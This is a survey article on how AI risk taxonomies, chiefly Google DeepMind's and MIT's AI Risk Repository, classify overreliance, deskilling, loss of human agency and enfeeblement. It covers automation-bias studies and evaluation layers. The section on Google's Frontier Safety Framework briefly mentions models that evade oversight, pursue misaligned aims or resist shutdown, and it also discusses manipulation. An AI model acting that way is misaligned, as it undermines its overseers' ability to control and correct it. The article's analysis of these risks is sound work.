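# Overreliance and loss of human agency in AI risk taxonomies

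## The harm, its names and the scales at which it occurs

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read medical scans, screen job applicants, write computer code or get advice on their private lives can come to rely on them too heavily. They may accept wrong answers, lose skills they have stopped practicing, or let a machine make decisions they used to make themselves. The literature on AI risk calls these harms overreliance, deskilling and loss of human agency, among other names, and nearly every broad catalogue of AI risks includes at least one of them.

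A risk taxonomy is an ordered set of categories for sorting possible harms. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024), a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had collected 74 of them by December 2025. The taxonomies differ on how to classify the harm of relying on AI, whom it affects and how bad it is. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from vocabulary, since writers use half a dozen terms for things that happen at different speeds and to different people.

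### The basic terms

Overreliance means accepting or depending on AI output more than its reliability warrants. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, write that it occurs when users start accepting incorrect outputs. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, also include delegating a decision that ought not to be delegated. They treat overreliance as a behavior and trust as a state of mind. A doctor, for example, may distrust a tool but follow it anyway because the waiting room is full. The opposite failure is underreliance, in which people ignore good advice from a machine, so simply using AI less is not a cure for overreliance. Some frameworks also use "overreliance" for emotional dependence on a chatbot, which is a different problem from accepting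 incorrect output.

One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when it is wrong or other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a clinician follows bad advice despite having contrary information, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

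Experimenters have produced both kinds in the laboratory. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and even among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study shows that radiologists are susceptible, but it is weak evidence of the size of the effect in a working hospital, because the AI was simulated, its error rate was far above that of tools in clinical use, and the readings did not affect any patient's treatment. For omission, the same review describes a smaller study in which ten British breast-screening readers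 looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) dropped from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

A person who gives the same wrong answer as a machine might have made that error without it, so such a match is not always automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study in computational pathology, therefore describes a stricter measure, which Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. It counts only the cases in which someone first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer.

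Cognitive offloading is letting a tool do mental work that a person would otherwise do. It can do little or no harm to the mind, as when an adult who already knows arithmetic uses a calculator, an example from Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) in *Brainrot*. The worry is that repeated offloading may lead to deskilling, the loss of a skill, in a person or a profession, because a machine now does the task. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe this as partial atrophy over time, with no single moment at which the skill is gone. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, attributes the damage to an accumulation of delegations that may each have been reasonable and efficient. It also restricts deskilling to skills the learner once had. That excludes trainees who never acquire a skill, although a profession can lose the skill that way too. There are hints of this in the interviews with recruiters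 in *Resume-ing Control* (2026), where some junior staff feared that they could not do parts of their job without AI.

Loss of human agency is a decline in people's power to make and carry out their own decisions, because AI systems make or steer them. It often accompanies deskilling but is separate from it. For example, a hospital could employ skilled diagnosticians but forbid them to overrule the software. Even without such a rule, a person may judge well and still let the AI decide. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which residents in breast imaging sometimes classified an image correctly despite seeing an erroneous AI estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

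Enfeeblement is the largest in scale of these notions. It means that a society loses competence and self-government by depending on AI, possibly irreversibly. The term entered AI-risk writing through work on catastrophic risks.

### One example at three scales

An invented case illustrates the differences. A radiologist is reading a chest scan that the software has marked as clear. She notices a faint shadow, but the tool is usually right and forty more scans are waiting, so she signs it off, and a tumor goes untreated for a year. This is overreliance at the individual scale. The harm to the patient may be grave, but a colleague's second look could have prevented it, and the radiologist can be more careful in future.

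Some years later the hospital has arranged its work around the tool. It employs fewer readers, and trainees seldom see a scan without the software's marks on it. One morning the system goes down and the department has to read unaided. It performs worse than it would have ten years earlier, although nobody on the staff can point to a day when anyone made a mistake. This is deskilling at the institutional scale. *AI as Teammate* proposes to remedy deskilling by reinstating the practice that the tool displaced. The hospital could in principle recover this way, but doing so takes time and money.

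A generation after that, the country trains nobody who can read a scan unaided, and the last people able to teach it have retired. If the software deteriorates, its supplier withdraws it, or a health minister wants to check whether its readings are still right, there is nobody to turn to and no way to recover the skill. This is enfeeblement, and it brings a loss of agency, since the country can no longer decide for itself how to diagnose its sick. The risk becomes civilization-scale when the same process runs through many skills and many countries at once, until it damages humanity's ability to run or steer its own affairs.

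The first two stages closely match harms in a table by Ibrahim and colleagues, which classifies the harms of overreliance by domain, scale and time. Under healthcare, the short-term individual harm is a doctor following an incorrect AI diagnosis, and the long-term one is the atrophy of diagnostic ability among professionals. The short-term institutional harm is a hospital system adopting AI diagnostics without adequate checks. In the long term, departments restructure their workflows around AI and human oversight shrinks. Scale and time change together in the invented case, but they are separate dimensions, since harm to an institution can be immediate and a single doctor can lose a skill over decades.

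The match is looser above the level of the institution. Apart from failures of governance, the societal harms in the paper mostly involve growing uniformity. In the short term, communities that take similar advice from AI come to make similar decisions. In the long term, writers who use the models converge on similar phrasings, culture grows more uniform, and norms shift toward seeking an algorithm's approval. A society could become more uniform in all these ways and still be quite capable of managing without AI. The paper has no civilization stage, but the last sentence of a revised version, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, comes closest when it warns that the technology might "irreversibly" diminish human capabilities. The World Economic Forum's *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience* (2026) calls the erosion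 of critical thinking at scale a systemic risk, using "systemic" loosely to mean society-wide.

The evidence also weakens from the first stage to the third. Controlled experiments and a count of real incidents support the first. In the revised version of their paper, Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and found that the number of cases involving overreliance grew between 2015 and 2025 and that these cases remained a sustained share of the total. For the second stage, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds the field evidence of skill loss limited and contested. The third stage is supported only by argument.

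One stage also doesn't inevitably lead to the next. Hospitals have good reasons to adopt these tools. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised cancer detection in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. A doctor who uses AI may perform better than before, even if their unaided performance declines.

Better systems would not necessarily remove the whole problem. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the errors of a better system are harder to detect, and that law and society will still require human oversight. Their argument covers reliance on wrong answers, but the later stages do not depend on the tool being wrong. If overreliance means relying on a system beyond its reliability, a nearly perfect scan reader would make the first stage rare almost by definition, but it would also give the hospital a strong reason to stop training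 people to read scans.

The revised version of the paper partly addresses this point. It distinguishes overreliance, a failure of judgment in a particular instance, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting the machine replace one's own judgment and learning, and accepts that either can occur without the other. It also distinguishes narrow from broad deskilling. Losing speed at mental arithmetic is narrow because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is well defined and errors usually do little harm. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could cause a broad loss across reasoning, writing and judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues give two reasons why this is worse. First, the models are not yet reliably correct across those areas. Second, people use these capacities to evaluate information of any kind. The second reason would still apply if better models removed the first.

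### How a taxonomy sorts a harm

A taxonomy is meant to help developers, auditors and regulators see the whole range of risks and decide where controls should go. It also guards against confusion when one word is used for different problems. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, and "overreliance" can be ambiguous in the same way. However, a risk listed in a taxonomy may still receive little research. Chalkidis and Søgaard reproduce the MIT taxonomy, which has a domain for harms in human-computer interaction, and then search the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Among some 18,000 papers in 2025, they find ten on cognitive and mental health and none on deskilling.

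Where a taxonomy places a harm depends on what it sorts by, and one option is cause. *Astra* (2026) classifies risks partly by whether they originate in development, deployment or usage. It puts over-reliance under usage, next to the malicious production of disinformation. The two have little in common except that they begin when somebody uses the system, so the taxonomy needs a further criterion, intent, to separate them. This scheme fits the radiologist's error well enough, but it fits the country's predicament badly because the causes include decades of hospital budgets and training policy as well as the use of the tool.

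Another option is to sort risks by the harm itself, by what people lose. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), written at an auditing firm, has a category called Autonomy and Agency that includes overreliance, automation bias and loss of meaningful human control. It complains, with some justification, that most taxonomies mix up risks, the mechanisms by which risks surface, and root causes. Its own category may have the same problem, since automation bias looks more like a mechanism than a harm.

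Authors can also sort harms by who is affected. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) includes a classification of victims for this purpose. Sorted this way, the radiology case becomes three entries, for the patient, the hospital and the country, and a reader may not notice that they describe one process. Mixed schemes can also place harms unexpectedly. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) report in *Risk of What?* that a well-known taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues puts loss of agency among interpersonal harms, although it has a separate class for harms to society at large.

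Fearnley and colleagues argue that AI safety assessments should cover physical and psychological harm but leave out systemic harm, meaning broad damage to communities and social structures. They reason that systemic harms are slow and indirect, and depend so much on politics and economics that engineers cannot assess them with existing methods. Since they list cognitive atrophy as a psychological harm, an assessment would include one radiologist's loss of skill but exclude the same loss across a country, where it is hardest to undo. Lost skills are also easy to leave out because they may go unnoticed until someone needs them, whereas a missed tumor eventually shows up on a scan. The harm framework of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, divides harms into tangible and intangible and notes that tangible ones are easier to detect.

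### Severity and likelihood

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the guidance from the US standards institute NIST, uses nearly the same formula. Severity is how bad a harm would be if it occurred, regardless of how likely it is. The distinction is easy to lose here because the more severe harms are probably the less likely ones. A doctor somewhere will almost certainly accept a wrong reading this week, and the harm is usually limited. A country may never lose the ability to read scans, but that would be far worse. A single combined score could rate these two harms similarly and hide whether each rating came from likelihood or severity.

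It is also easy to miss that the harm lasts longer and becomes harder to reverse from the radiologist to the country, even if no single error is larger. Khan and Prithula treat duration and reversibility as attributes that change how serious a harm is, which is why the later stages are severe.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade "severity" from 0 to 5, but in their worked example, on leaks of personal data, the grade is largely a measure of frequency. It is based on how often a model fails under test, so a disclosure rate of 51% earns a 4 and 84% earns a 5. The grade is still useful to an auditor. The firm has defined such assessments for five areas, which do not include Autonomy and Agency, so overreliance is in the taxonomy but has no grade.

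Three questions, then, make the frameworks comparable:

- Place: under which heading does the harm stand, and what stands beside it?
- Scale: does it befall individual users, institutions or whole societies, and does the framework reach as far as civilization?
- Severity: how bad do the authors hold it to be if it occurs, leaving aside how likely it is, or do they not grade it at all?

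## Google DeepMind's taxonomies of harm

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, has published taxonomies of AI harm since 2021. Laura Weidinger is the first author of most of them, and Slattery and colleagues used one as the starting point for the MIT taxonomy. Overreliance has appeared in them from the beginning, but the heading it was listed under and the meaning of the word both changed between 2021 and 2023. The company also has a separate set of rules for its models' most dangerous capabilities, which do not include overreliance.

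### Trusting a chatbot too much

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and automation, access and environmental harms. The team finished its work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Most customer-service bots and voice assistants did not yet run on language models then, so much of the paper is about anticipated risks.

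Overreliance belongs to the fifth area, which covers harms that arise when users trust a language model too much or treat it as human. Weidinger and colleagues trace it to anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to things that lack them. A machine that converses fluently can seem human because people normally converse with other people. Its users may infer that it also has a stable identity, empathy or sound reasoning, and then trust it more than they should. This can happen even when users know they are talking to a machine. Weidinger and colleagues cite work by Kim and Sundar in which people gave more credence to information from more human-like chatbots, although they knew the chatbots were machines.

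The paper illustrates the risk with an invented exchange in which an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioral therapy. The user may only be disappointed, or may follow bad advice in a crisis. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that people who trust a system "blindly" may yield effective control to it and act on errors that proper oversight would have caught. This is a loss of agency, although the paper does not list it as a separate risk.

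Anthropomorphism explains overreliance on companion chatbots better than it explains overreliance in hospitals. The radiologist in the earlier example defers to software that has no personality. Anthropomorphism is one of several causes of overreliance, and the 2021 taxonomy does not list the others.

Parts of the same problem appear in other areas. Harm from false medical or legal advice comes under misinformation. The sixth area includes the concern that workers may end up in narrow jobs checking a language model's output for errors, with less autonomy than before and little chance to develop skills. The path from trusting a wrong answer to the deskilling of a profession is therefore spread across three areas.

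The fifth area mostly concerns one person in one conversation. The sixth covers wider social harms, many of which Weidinger and colleagues describe as more abstract or indirect, though no less pressing. They leave out risks from superintelligence or from capabilities several years away. They also concede that they have probably missed risks that become visible only over time. Deskilling is a good candidate, since a person who has just started to use a tool still has the skills that the tool may later erode.

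The paper labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated" according to the state of the evidence. It does not grade severity, so even a catastrophic harm could be labelled anticipated. In the fifth area, the only observed risk is that companies reinforce stereotypes when they give a submissive assistant a female name and voice. Overreliance is labelled anticipated, meaning that its likelihood and circumstances need further analysis, but that label is out of date given the incidents that Ibrahim and colleagues have since counted.

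A shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), followed at a conference on fairness and accountability. It kept the six areas but renamed some of them. It also gave manipulation its own entry, which had previously been shared with the exploitation of users' trust. It still described overreliance as a result of anthropomorphism and as a risk that was only anticipated.

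### From interaction to autonomy

The larger change came a year later. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, widened the subject from text to systems that also produce images, audio and video. They merged the taxonomies then in circulation into a new list of six harm areas:

- representation and toxicity harms
- misinformation harms
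- information and safety harms, such as leaking private data or explaining how to make a biological weapon
- malicious use
- human autonomy and integrity harms
- socioeconomic and environmental harms

The new list no longer has an area for human-computer interaction. Stereotypes are now in the first area, and overreliance and manipulation are in the fifth, where the harm consists in AI systems "compromising human agency, or circumventing meaningful human control". The new heading describes what the person loses, whereas the old one described where the harm arises, in a conversation between a person and a machine. The fifth area includes three harms besides overreliance, two of which have little to do with reliance.

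| Entry under human autonomy and integrity | What it covers | Example in the paper | Kind of example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of personal integrity | Using someone's identity or likeness without consent | A deepfake of a person who did not agree to it | Real |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Exploiting trust, or nudging or coercing people to act against their will | An AI assistant persuading someone to harm themselves | Real |
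| Overreliance | Making people emotionally or materially dependent on the model | Weaker critical thinking after excessive use | Hypothetical |
| Misappropriation and exploitation | Using content or data insensitively, or without consent or fair pay | Training an image model on an artist's work without permission | Real |

Weidinger and colleagues (2023) define overreliance as "causing people to become emotionally or materially dependent on the model". The definition doesn't mention errors, so it covers even a programmer who can no longer work without an assistant that never makes mistakes. The radiologist who signs off one wrong reading isn't dependent on the software, and her case would fit better under misinformation, where the paper puts false beliefs that people form from a system's output. This definition of overreliance is closer to what Ibrahim and colleagues call overdependence,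 which they illustrate with deskilling.

The heading is also broader than the four entries under it. None of them deals directly with people who keep their skills but hand over their decisions, like the diagnosticians whose hospital forbids them to overrule the software. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), an update by much of the same team, made this gap less visible by redefining the area as compromising human agency or self-determination, or exploiting psychological vulnerabilities. The new definition drops the words about human control, so it focuses more on what a system does to a user's mind and less on who makes the decision.

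Both teams present the taxonomy as a synthesis of earlier ones, meant to organize a survey of safety tests, and neither claims it as a new contribution. It would therefore be wrong to read too much into single phrases, though the phrases still determine what the teams look for in the survey.

### Overreliance at three layers of evaluation

The 2023 paper mainly proposes a way to test for harm. Weidinger and colleagues borrow from safety engineering the idea that checking each component of a complex system does not show that the whole is safe, because accidents also come from how parts and people interact. They therefore distinguish three layers of evaluation, each taking in more context than the last.

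The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, such as its outputs and training data. At the human interaction layer, evaluators study the people who use the system and how well they perform with it. The systemic impact layer covers the institutions, economy and natural environment around them. The layers overlap, and researchers can work on all of them at once. In the paper's example of misinformation, researchers can test how often a model produces falsehoods, whether people believe them, and whether trust in public information declines.

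The same steps apply to overreliance. Suppose junior doctors start consulting a chatbot about their diagnoses. At the capability layer, evaluators would measure how often the chatbot is wrong and whether it sounds just as confident when it is. They could also check for the behavior that worried Weidinger's team in 2021, such as claiming to have feelings or professional qualifications. Because these tests don't involve doctors, they would show whether the chatbot behaves in ways that invite misplaced trust, but not whether doctors actually trust it too much.

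Overreliance can first be seen at the human interaction layer. To measure it in the usual sense, a behavioral experiment could give doctors cases in which the chatbot is sometimes wrong and record how often they follow it. Dependence takes longer to measure. Evaluators would have to test the doctors without the chatbot at the start and again after some months of use, and compare them with colleagues who never had it. Emotional dependence would require different instruments, perhaps interviews or records of how use changes over time. Weidinger and colleagues recommend such long-term designs because some effects emerge only with prolonged use. They cite Sherry Turkle's hypothesis that the isolation caused by overusing technology may appear between sessions. If so, an experimenter who watched only the sessions would miss it.

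Evaluations at the systemic layer study hospitals and groups of trainees rather than individual doctors. A health service might introduce the chatbot in some hospitals before others and compare how their departments cope when it is unavailable, or track how many trainees still learn to diagnose unaided. Two of the paper's general observations apply here. An effect too small to detect in any one user may be clear across a population. People may also trust a system more because their friends and colleagues use it, so an individual's trust may depend partly on how widely the system has spread.

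The capability layer is less useful for this harm than for most. A model that produces fewer falsehoods should mislead fewer people, so a capability test is a reasonable early warning of misinformation. But people may depend more on a model as it improves, as with the nearly perfect scan reader, so a developer could improve every capability score and make dependence at the third layer worse.

The other two layers are harder to work on. Weidinger and colleagues hold that evaluation at the human interaction layer always requires human participants, and they reject simulated participants because the method is too immature to support responsible decisions. Systemic effects are noisy, and researchers may be unable to observe them directly until after release. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), DeepMind's account of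 its practice, describes a related difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma. People understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, but by then they have less power to change it. Slow skill loss is a hard case, because by the time it shows up in a survey, the tool may already be part of how a profession trains its members.

*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a post on Google DeepMind's site, gives model developers the main responsibility for capability tests. It describes application developers as best placed to study human interaction, and third parties such as public bodies as best placed to study systemic impact. This division is sensible in terms of access to information, but it gives the company training a model the main responsibility only for capability tests, the layer that is least informative about overreliance. Because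 Google makes both the Gemini models and the Gemini app, it is less able than most to limit itself to those tests.

### Few tests, mostly of the model alone

Weidinger and colleagues gathered all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 10, 2023, and sorted them by harm area, layer and type of output. According to Weidinger and Isaac, 85.6% of the evaluations across all harms were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic layer. Human autonomy and integrity was one of the three harm areas with the most pronounced shortage of tests. The other two were information and safety harms, and socioeconomic and environmental harms.

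Rauh and colleagues repeated the exercise with a systematic search and found more than 200 evaluations from January 2018 to mid-December 2023. Of these, 95 dealt with representation and toxicity. Human autonomy and integrity was again among the areas with notably few evaluations, though these were more likely than those in most other areas to look beyond the model and cover human interaction or systemic impact.

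Neither survey gives a good measure of work on overreliance. Both chart their results by harm area, which groups studies of dependence with studies of manipulation and deepfakes. Both also count only evaluations that researchers had applied to generative AI. That is fair for a survey of generative AI, but it leaves out a good deal of what psychologists learned about how people defer to machines before anyone tested it with a chatbot. It also excludes much of the other experimental work on automation bias, such as the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues.

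A low count could also understate the problem if the available methods are the wrong ones. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) argues that current evaluations systematically miss harms that emerge through sustained engagement with AI. It points to medicine and the car industry, which have long studied a product's effects on people during development and after release. The comparison with medicine is apt for dependence, since a drug trial that gave each volunteer a single dose would reveal very little about addiction.

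Weidinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that DeepMind had evaluated its Gemini Ultra model against a policy that focused on areas including child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and inclusion, and harassment. Overreliance is not among the areas they name. The tests concentrated on the model's outputs as early signs of harm. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out whether a user who receives false information from an AI system will believe it or spot the mistake, which is the question of overreliance in its usual sense. They write that DeepMind is adding studies of people to its methods, and that several leading laboratories have already run experiments on how AI affects its users.

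### Dependence on AI assistants

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length report by Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, is DeepMind's fullest treatment of dependence. It covers assistants that plan and carry out actions for a user, such as booking travel or managing correspondence. This changes the risks of relying on AI, because users can ignore a chatbot's advice but may learn what an assistant decided only afterward, if at all.

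The report separates emotional and material dependence, which the 2023 definition had joined with an "or". Emotional dependence exposes users to exploitation by whoever controls the assistant. Material dependence means needing the assistant to get things done. Gabriel and colleagues object to companies that foster this need without an adequate commitment to the people who have it, since a company can withdraw a product or change it overnight. On this view, the wrong lies partly in the company's relationship with its users, so it can occur even if the assistant works perfectly. The report also lists a slower harm, that an assistant may limit its user's opportunities for personal development.

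"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" distinguishes between trust in an assistant's competence, the belief that it can do the task, and trust in its alignment, the belief that it acts in the user's interest. Either belief can be mistaken, but accuracy tests only check the first. For example, an assistant might book excellent hotels, but always from a partner of the company that made it. Users would be right to trust its competence but not its alignment. Those who relied on it would lose a little control over their own choices, even if it never gave them a wrong answer.

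At the level of society, the report considers what happens when many people have assistants that interact with one another, and when others have none. Such effects would not appear in a test of one user with one assistant. They also make dependence less of a personal choice. If employers and public offices assume that everyone has an assistant, a person who would rather manage without one will lose time and miss opportunities. The report does not rank these harms by severity.

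### Manipulation has a threshold and dependence does not

Google grades the severity of harm in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1), which sets out procedures for severe risks from the company's most capable models. The framework uses thresholds called critical capability levels, which describe the capabilities that could give a model a heightened risk of causing severe harm if nobody took precautions. A lower tier, the tracked capability levels, covers harm that is significant but not severe. Google does not quantify either term. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must assess the remaining risk and find it acceptable before general release.

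There are thresholds in four domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- AI research and development, together with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend

Dependence is not among them, nor are deskilling and overreliance under any other name.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google introduced a category for manipulation, which the 2023 taxonomy had listed next to overreliance. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative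 said that DeepMind had developed a new suite of evaluations for manipulation, some with human participants. Tests with human participants belong to the second layer of evaluation in the 2023 paper.

The framework in Google DeepMind (2025) sets no threshold for dependence, which shows that Google has not graded dependence as a severe risk, but not that Google considers it mild or less severe than manipulation. Although the framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity", its design offers a simpler explanation for the missing threshold. Google treats manipulation as misuse, in which a hostile person or group uses the model to cause harm, and dependence usually involves no such person or group. The thresholds also describe capabilities, and it is hard to name a capability at which people can come to depend on a model too much. People rely heavily on satellite navigation, for example,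 which has very few capabilities. Google states that its other responsibility practices deal with risks outside the framework, and that it continues to look for further domains of severe risk.

Speed may also matter. Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach it, partly because the harm would unfold more slowly and society could defend itself. Enfeeblement would presumably be slower still. But its slowness is less reassuring, because the defense against manipulation relies on people who can think for themselves, and dependence may erode their ability to do so.

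The framework addresses loss of human control only narrowly. One tracked level applies when a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". That level concerns a model that works against its overseers. No level covers passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising real oversight because of trust, speed or complexity and no AI opposes them. The highest threshold for research is reached when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google worries that such a model could let others build far more powerful systems very quickly, and that society might lose some of its ability to manage AI risks. The framework has no test for whether researchers would still understand their field after handing it over.

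The framework's closest phrase to society-wide dependence is "structural risks", which Google lists beside misuse and misalignment as a pathway to severe harm but does not define. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a DeepMind paper that the framework cites for its safeguards, does define the term. The paper divides the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that come from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, where no single one is at fault and correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

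A country whose doctors gradually lose the ability to read medical scans fits this description of structural risk well, because each hospital made a defensible choice and none could have preserved the skill alone. Shah and colleagues nevertheless set structural risks aside, on the grounds that the category is very broad, its risks often need separate solutions, and the remedies tend to be new norms and institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply. They also set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of them. The radiologist's missed tumor would be a mistake in this sense, since the software errs without anyone intending harm. The two risks that the paper does address both involve an adversary, either a person who misuses the AI or the AI itself.

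## The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues built the AI Risk Repository to combine the views of many groups, whereas each of DeepMind's taxonomies reflects the view of one. The repository consists of a database of risks copied from published documents, and two taxonomies for sorting them. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm, and has separate subdomains for overreliance and loss of human agency. The Causal Taxonomy sorts the same risks by who or what causes them, whether the outcome was expected, and when it occurs.

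### Collecting the risks

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, an index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for documents that propose a classification of AI risks. Together with recommendations from experts, the searches produced 17,288 articles. Two researchers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their decisions and put the most promising articles first. They stopped when further screening seemed unlikely to find anything relevant. The team then read 91 articles in full and included 43 documents, about half from the search and the rest from reference lists, citations and experts. By March 2025 it had added 22 more.

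The team wanted broad classifications, so it excluded documents about a single sector, place or category of risk. The rule suits a general catalogue, but it leaves out much of the writing that deals most closely with reliance on AI. A taxonomy of AI risks in hospitals would not qualify, and neither would the table by Ibrahim and colleagues, which covers only the harms of overreliance.

For each risk in an eligible document, one team member entered its name, description and page number in a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording. The first version, released in August 2024, had about 770 entries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes the third update, which brought the database to more than 1,700 entries from 74 frameworks. Slattery and colleagues gave the exact number as 1,725 when they published the work in the journal *Patterns* in 2026.

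### Altering DeepMind's taxonomy until the risks fit

The team built the Domain Taxonomy using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers choose an existing framework and try to sort their material into it. They look for common themes in whatever does not fit, change the framework to accommodate them, and try again. This is faster than building categories from nothing, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the first framework influences how researchers see everything they sort afterward.

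The team chose the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind as its framework. The taxonomy was broad and among the most cited in the collection, and DeepMind had revised it over several publications. The team also borrowed descriptions from the 2021 and 2023 versions. One researcher sorted 100 risks, discussed with a colleague the ones that did not fit, and revised the categories, then repeated the process with another 100 before sorting the remaining 577. The largest group of risks that did not fit concerned technical failures and security weaknesses in AI systems. The original taxonomy had no category for these, so the team added a domain for failures and grouped security with privacy.

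The area for human-computer interaction changed as well:

| Stage | Entries under human-computer interaction |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy | Stereotypes implied by an assistant's gender or ethnic identity; overreliance and unsafe use caused by anthropomorphism; exploitation of users' trust; nudging, deception and manipulation |
| After the first 100 risks | Overreliance, unsafe use and loss of social connection; delegation of essential decisions, causing loss of skills, autonomy or meaning |
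| After the second 100 risks | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |

Loss of agency, which DeepMind mentioned in 2021 but did not list as a risk, now has its own heading. This is probably the synthesis's most useful contribution to the subject. Deskilling is not named in any of the 24 current subdomains. "Loss of skills" was part of a heading after the first round, but the team dropped it when they shortened the labels.

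Because the MIT team started from the 2022 version, it also kept the heading of human-computer interaction, which DeepMind itself dropped in 2023.

### Overreliance in 5.1, loss of agency in 5.2

Human-computer interaction is the fifth of the seven domains. The current definitions of its two subdomains are on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page.

Subdomain 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use, covers users who anthropomorphize, trust or rely on AI systems in ways that lead to "emotional or material dependence" and to inappropriate relationships with or expectations of the systems. The phrase about dependence resembles DeepMind's 2023 definition. The MIT definition also includes other people exploiting that trust, and harm from using AI inappropriately in critical situations such as a medical emergency. Under this definition, overreliance can also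 compromise autonomy and weaken social ties.

Subdomain 5.2, loss of human agency and autonomy, applies when people delegate key decisions to AI, or when AI systems make decisions that diminish human control and autonomy. People may then feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled".

So 5.1 is mainly about how a user regards and uses a system, and 5.2 is mainly about who makes the decision. The radiologist who signs off on a wrong reading belongs in 5.1, and the hospital that forbids its doctors to overrule the software belongs in 5.2. The distinction is less clear for a doctor who still makes every decision but can no longer do so unaided. She is materially dependent, which suggests 5.1, and perhaps cognitively enfeebled, which suggests 5.2. Both definitions include loss of autonomy, so that criterion doesn't help classify her case.

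Subdomains 5.1 and 5.2 both cover risks to individuals and to society, so scale does not distinguish them either. In their longer description of 5.2, Slattery and colleagues begin with people who let AI decide what they eat, how they spend their money or which career they pursue. They go on to organizations that hand control to AI to cut costs or keep up with competitors, and end with widespread job losses and a growing sense of helplessness in the general population. The description of 5.1 is mostly about individuals, but it also covers a society in which people prefer the company of machines and their ties to one another weaken.

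### How often the harm appears

In the March 2025 version, subdomain 5.1 contained 4% of the classified risks and 5.2 contained 3%. At least one risk from 5.1 appeared in 32% of documents, and at least one from 5.2 appeared in 33%. Human-computer interaction, the domain containing both, appeared in 49% of documents. Misinformation was the only domain that appeared in fewer, at 46%. Unfair discrimination, a single subdomain, appeared in 63%.

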